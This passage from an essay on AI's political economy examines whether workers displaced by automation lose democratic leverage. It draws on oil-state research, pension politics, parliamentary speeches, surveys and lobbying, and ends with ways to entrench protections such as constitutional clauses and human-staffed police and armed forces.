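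Oil states offer some evidence, because their rulers can get rich without much help from most of the population. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both had resource income of just over $8,000 a person between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same ruler since the 1970s. Deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea, where most people remained very poor. Eibl and Hertog, in *From Rents to Welfare*, argue that Oman's rulers spent more on welfare because rebels had threatened to overthrow them. Comparing countries around the world, they found that such threats increased welfare in oil-rich states.

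So a threat can win benefits for people whose work the state hardly needs. But it didn't win Omanis control of their government. Drago and Laine also point out that a ruler can go back to repression once the threat passes, and they expect AI to detect most rebellions early and drones to defeat the rest.

Destructive power would be a poor basis for democracy. If a few people can each make a dangerous virus, each of them has something like a veto, while the majority has no more say than before. A strike, by contrast, does limited damage and can end with a deal. A government threatened with a virus would also have a strong reason to watch everyone closely, and most voters would probably support the surveillance.

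Pensioners are a more encouraging example. They don't work, but in 2024 about three quarters of American citizens aged 65 and over voted, compared with just under half of those aged 18 to 24. British governments of different parties have kept a rule that raises the state pension each year by the highest of earnings growth, inflation or 2.5%.

Pensioners' votes give them a lot of influence in a healthy democracy, but that democracy still depends on people who work. Workers also have their own reasons to support pensions, since they expect to become pensioners and many would have to support their parents if the state didn't. Greek governments repeatedly cut pensions after 2010, even though pensioners could vote, because the country needed loans from foreign lenders who insisted on spending cuts. If nobody worked, there would be no younger group with its own economic power to take the pensioners'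 side.

### Does oil weaken democracy?

Governments funded mainly by oil have less need for their citizens' taxes, so they are the nearest existing parallel to governments funded mainly by AI profits. Ross (2015) reviewed hundreds of studies and found robust evidence that oil helps authoritarian governments survive.

Haber and Menaldo (2008), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, disagree. Most earlier studies compared countries with one another, but oil-rich countries may be less democratic for other reasons. Haber and Menaldo followed each country over time and found that dependence on oil and minerals didn't undermine democracy.

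Andersen and Ross re-examined the same historical data in *The big oil change* (2014). They accept that the finding may hold before the 1970s, but find a pronounced effect since about 1980. In the 1970s many governments took control of their oil industries, so the profits began to go to rulers instead of foreign companies. Lall handled gaps in the data differently and reached the same conclusion. Who controls the money evidently matters, which suggests that AI profits would be more dangerous to democracy in a government's hands than spread among many private owners.

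The effect also differs between countries. *Oil, Democracy, and Context*, which pools the results of earlier studies, finds a negative link between oil and democracy overall, but the link varies by region and by a country's institutions. Masi and Ricciuti's *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy* compares each of 12 countries with a weighted mix of similar countries that had no oil shock. The shock harmed democracy in the long run in most of the 12, but not in those that were already highly democratic.

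Norway is the best-known of the successes. About 30% of its government's revenue comes from oil, and its oil fund is worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 a person. Norway had been a stable democracy with little corruption for decades before it found oil, which is good news for countries that already have strong institutions when AI profits arrive. But most Norwegians still work and pay tax, and people still staff its army and police. Norway has shown that a democracy can manage a very large income from oil, but not that it can survive when its people have no labour or taxes to withhold.

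Boix (2021), in *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, also thinks that growth and capable governments may soften the effects of AI in advanced democracies. Drago and Laine suggest using the share of government revenue that comes from corporate taxes to tell whether a country is becoming more like the oil states. In 2022 that share was 11.5% in the average OECD country, while Saudi Arabia got about 75% of its revenue from oil. If taxes on AI companies bring a rich country's share anywhere near 75%, its government will depend much less on taxing its people's income than it does today.

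### What parties and voters want now

Politicians have barely begun to discuss how to share AI's profits. In *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) collected about 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. They found 19,411 speeches containing words related to AI and automation, then used a language model to pick out the 5,317 that concerned work. The model agreed with a human coder on whether a speech concerned work 98% of the time in a sample of 538 speeches, and 86% of the time in a second, deliberately difficult sample.

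They then sorted the policies that speakers proposed.

| Response | Examples | Share of mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Enabling AI and investing in it | Support for firms, infrastructure | 55.2% |
| Regulation and restriction | Worker safeguards, moratoria, robot taxes | 21.8% |
| Training | Reskilling, AI literacy | 20.6% |
| Compensation | Unemployment insurance, shorter hours, basic income | 2.3% |

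Roughly nine in ten radical-left speeches with a clear view of AI's effects on work treated AI as a threat. Among liberal, conservative, Christian-democratic and radical-right parties, 80% to 86% of such speeches mentioned opportunities. The radical right's position is surprising, because earlier research found that workers at risk from automation are more likely to vote for radical-right parties. Parties in government were more positive about AI than parties in opposition.

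Even in early 2026, only about 0.6% of speeches were about AI and work, and speeches don't themselves change the law. Chueri and Törnberg suggest that compensation is rare because AI hasn't yet harmed enough people to create a large group that demands it. That fits the modest job losses so far. But if people's influence depends on their work, a group that forms after most people have lost their jobs may be too weak to win much compensation.

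Voters seem readier than parliaments to restrict machines. In 2017, the Pew Research Center asked Americans to imagine a future in which machines could do most human jobs. About 85% favoured limiting machines to dangerous or unhealthy work, with similar support in both main parties. A smaller majority, 60%, supported a guaranteed income, including about twice as many Democrats as Republicans. Opinion may have changed since, and the questions didn't mention the cost.

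Gallego, Kuo and colleagues (2022) found a similar preference in a Spanish survey that included an experiment. Workers who worried about technology were no more likely than others to demand compensation, but were more likely to want the government to slow technological change. In other research that Chueri and Törnberg cite, workers at risk do support compensation, though not necessarily spending on retraining, so the question isn't settled.

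Warning people about automation may not change which policies they support. In three survey experiments, the political scientist Baobao Zhang told American workers about the effects of automation. The workers became more convinced that it threatened jobs, but their views on welfare, immigration and trade stayed the same. Losing a job might change their views more than reading about the risk did.

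AI companies already have clear political aims and plenty of money. OpenAI spent $1.76 million lobbying the American federal government in 2024, almost seven times as much as in 2023. Meta, which has many interests besides AI, spent about $24 million. Election spending is much larger. Leading the Future, a political group whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised $125 million in 2025 to support candidates who favour light regulation. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group that supports stronger AI safeguards.

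These sums are small compared with what a law could cost the industry. If a law would cost AI companies $1 billion a year for ten years, spending $100 million to fight it pays off if the spending lowers the law's chance of passing by more than one percentage point. Most of this money has gone into fights over AI safety and state regulation, and in 2026 unions still won several of the job laws they wanted in California. An industry that stood to save hundreds of billions of dollars in wages could afford to spend far more.

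### Should people set the rules while they still have leverage?

If workers are going to lose influence, they have good reason to use it soon. Leicht points out in *AI & Jobs* that a government could stop paying a basic income once its recipients have no leverage. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) describes a world in which elites have no reason to support a basic income and some reason to undo earlier reforms such as public education. He presents this as an unlikely extreme, and it is conjecture, but early rules would have to guard against it.

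Acting early is difficult too. Leicht thinks politicians want to do something about AI and jobs but have no policy that is both workable and popular. Most Americans opposed a basic income in 2020, for example, and he expects countries that restrict AI heavily to lose out to competitors. He suggests combining measures, such as temporary limits on AI and incentives to build AI that helps workers instead of replacing them. The human-only rules of 2025 and 2026 were easier to pass than his essay implies, but most cost very little.

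Legislators also don't know which jobs will need protection in ten years, or whether people will need it at all. A detailed rule written today could easily protect the wrong jobs. An agreement about who gets the profits is safer to make early, because it costs little if the profits never arrive.

But passing a rule early isn't enough to make it last. If it exists because workers are strong today, it will need other support once they are weak. In Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, giving more people the vote solved this problem because it changed who would make later decisions. A basic income wouldn't solve the problem if the legislature could cut the payments a year later.

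### What would make the rules hard to repeal?

A constitution can protect a benefit after its supporters have lost influence. The Illinois constitution forbids the state to reduce public employees' pensions. Legislators cut them in 2013 to save money, but the state's supreme court unanimously struck down the law in 2015. Michigan's constitution protects public pensions too, but after Detroit went bankrupt in 2013, a federal judge ruled that bankruptcy law overrode it. Many of the city's retired workers lost their yearly increases and 4.5% of their pensions.

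Constitutional protection is also hard to get. An amendment to the US Constitution needs the support of three quarters of the states, so any 13 can block one. Mistakes in an amendment are equally hard to correct. If a constitution reserved medicine for human doctors and AI later became much safer, patients could die for decades while reformers tried to amend it. It makes more sense to entrench voting rights or a share of AI income than a particular job.

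Alaska has tried something close to a share of income. Voters amended the constitution in 1976 to put part of the state's oil revenue into a permanent fund, and the state has paid residents a yearly dividend from it since 1982. In 1999, 83% of voters opposed spending the fund's earnings on government. But the constitution protects only the fund's principal, and in 2016, after oil revenue had fallen, the governor cut the dividend from about $2,050 to $1,022. The state's supreme court let the cut stand. The fund still exists, but legislators now decide each year how much of its income to pay residents.

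Putting the assets in each person's own name might make them harder to take, because people would notice the loss and could sue, but it doesn't guarantee protection. In 2010 Hungary's government told about three million people to move their private pension savings to the state or lose future state pension rights. Nearly all of them did so, and the government gained about $14 billion.

All these protections depend on courts that will rule against the government and officials who will obey the courts. A legislature can help by letting people sue to enforce a rule themselves, a provision California dropped from SB 947. It can also require that judges, police officers, soldiers and election officials be human, since governments use them to enforce their will. This rule would be worth having even if AI did the work better and nobody needed the wages, because an illegal order could fail if enough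 people refused it. They would need real authority to refuse and enough time to decide, since an officer who has two seconds to approve each of a drone's targets adds almost no protection.

If a country exempted its armed forces from limits on AI to keep up with its rivals, AI would replace many of the soldiers who could refuse to act against their own people. The country could instead automate only its defences against foreign armies and require human soldiers and police at home. Several independent bodies would then need to share control of the automated weapons, so that no single leader could turn them on the public.
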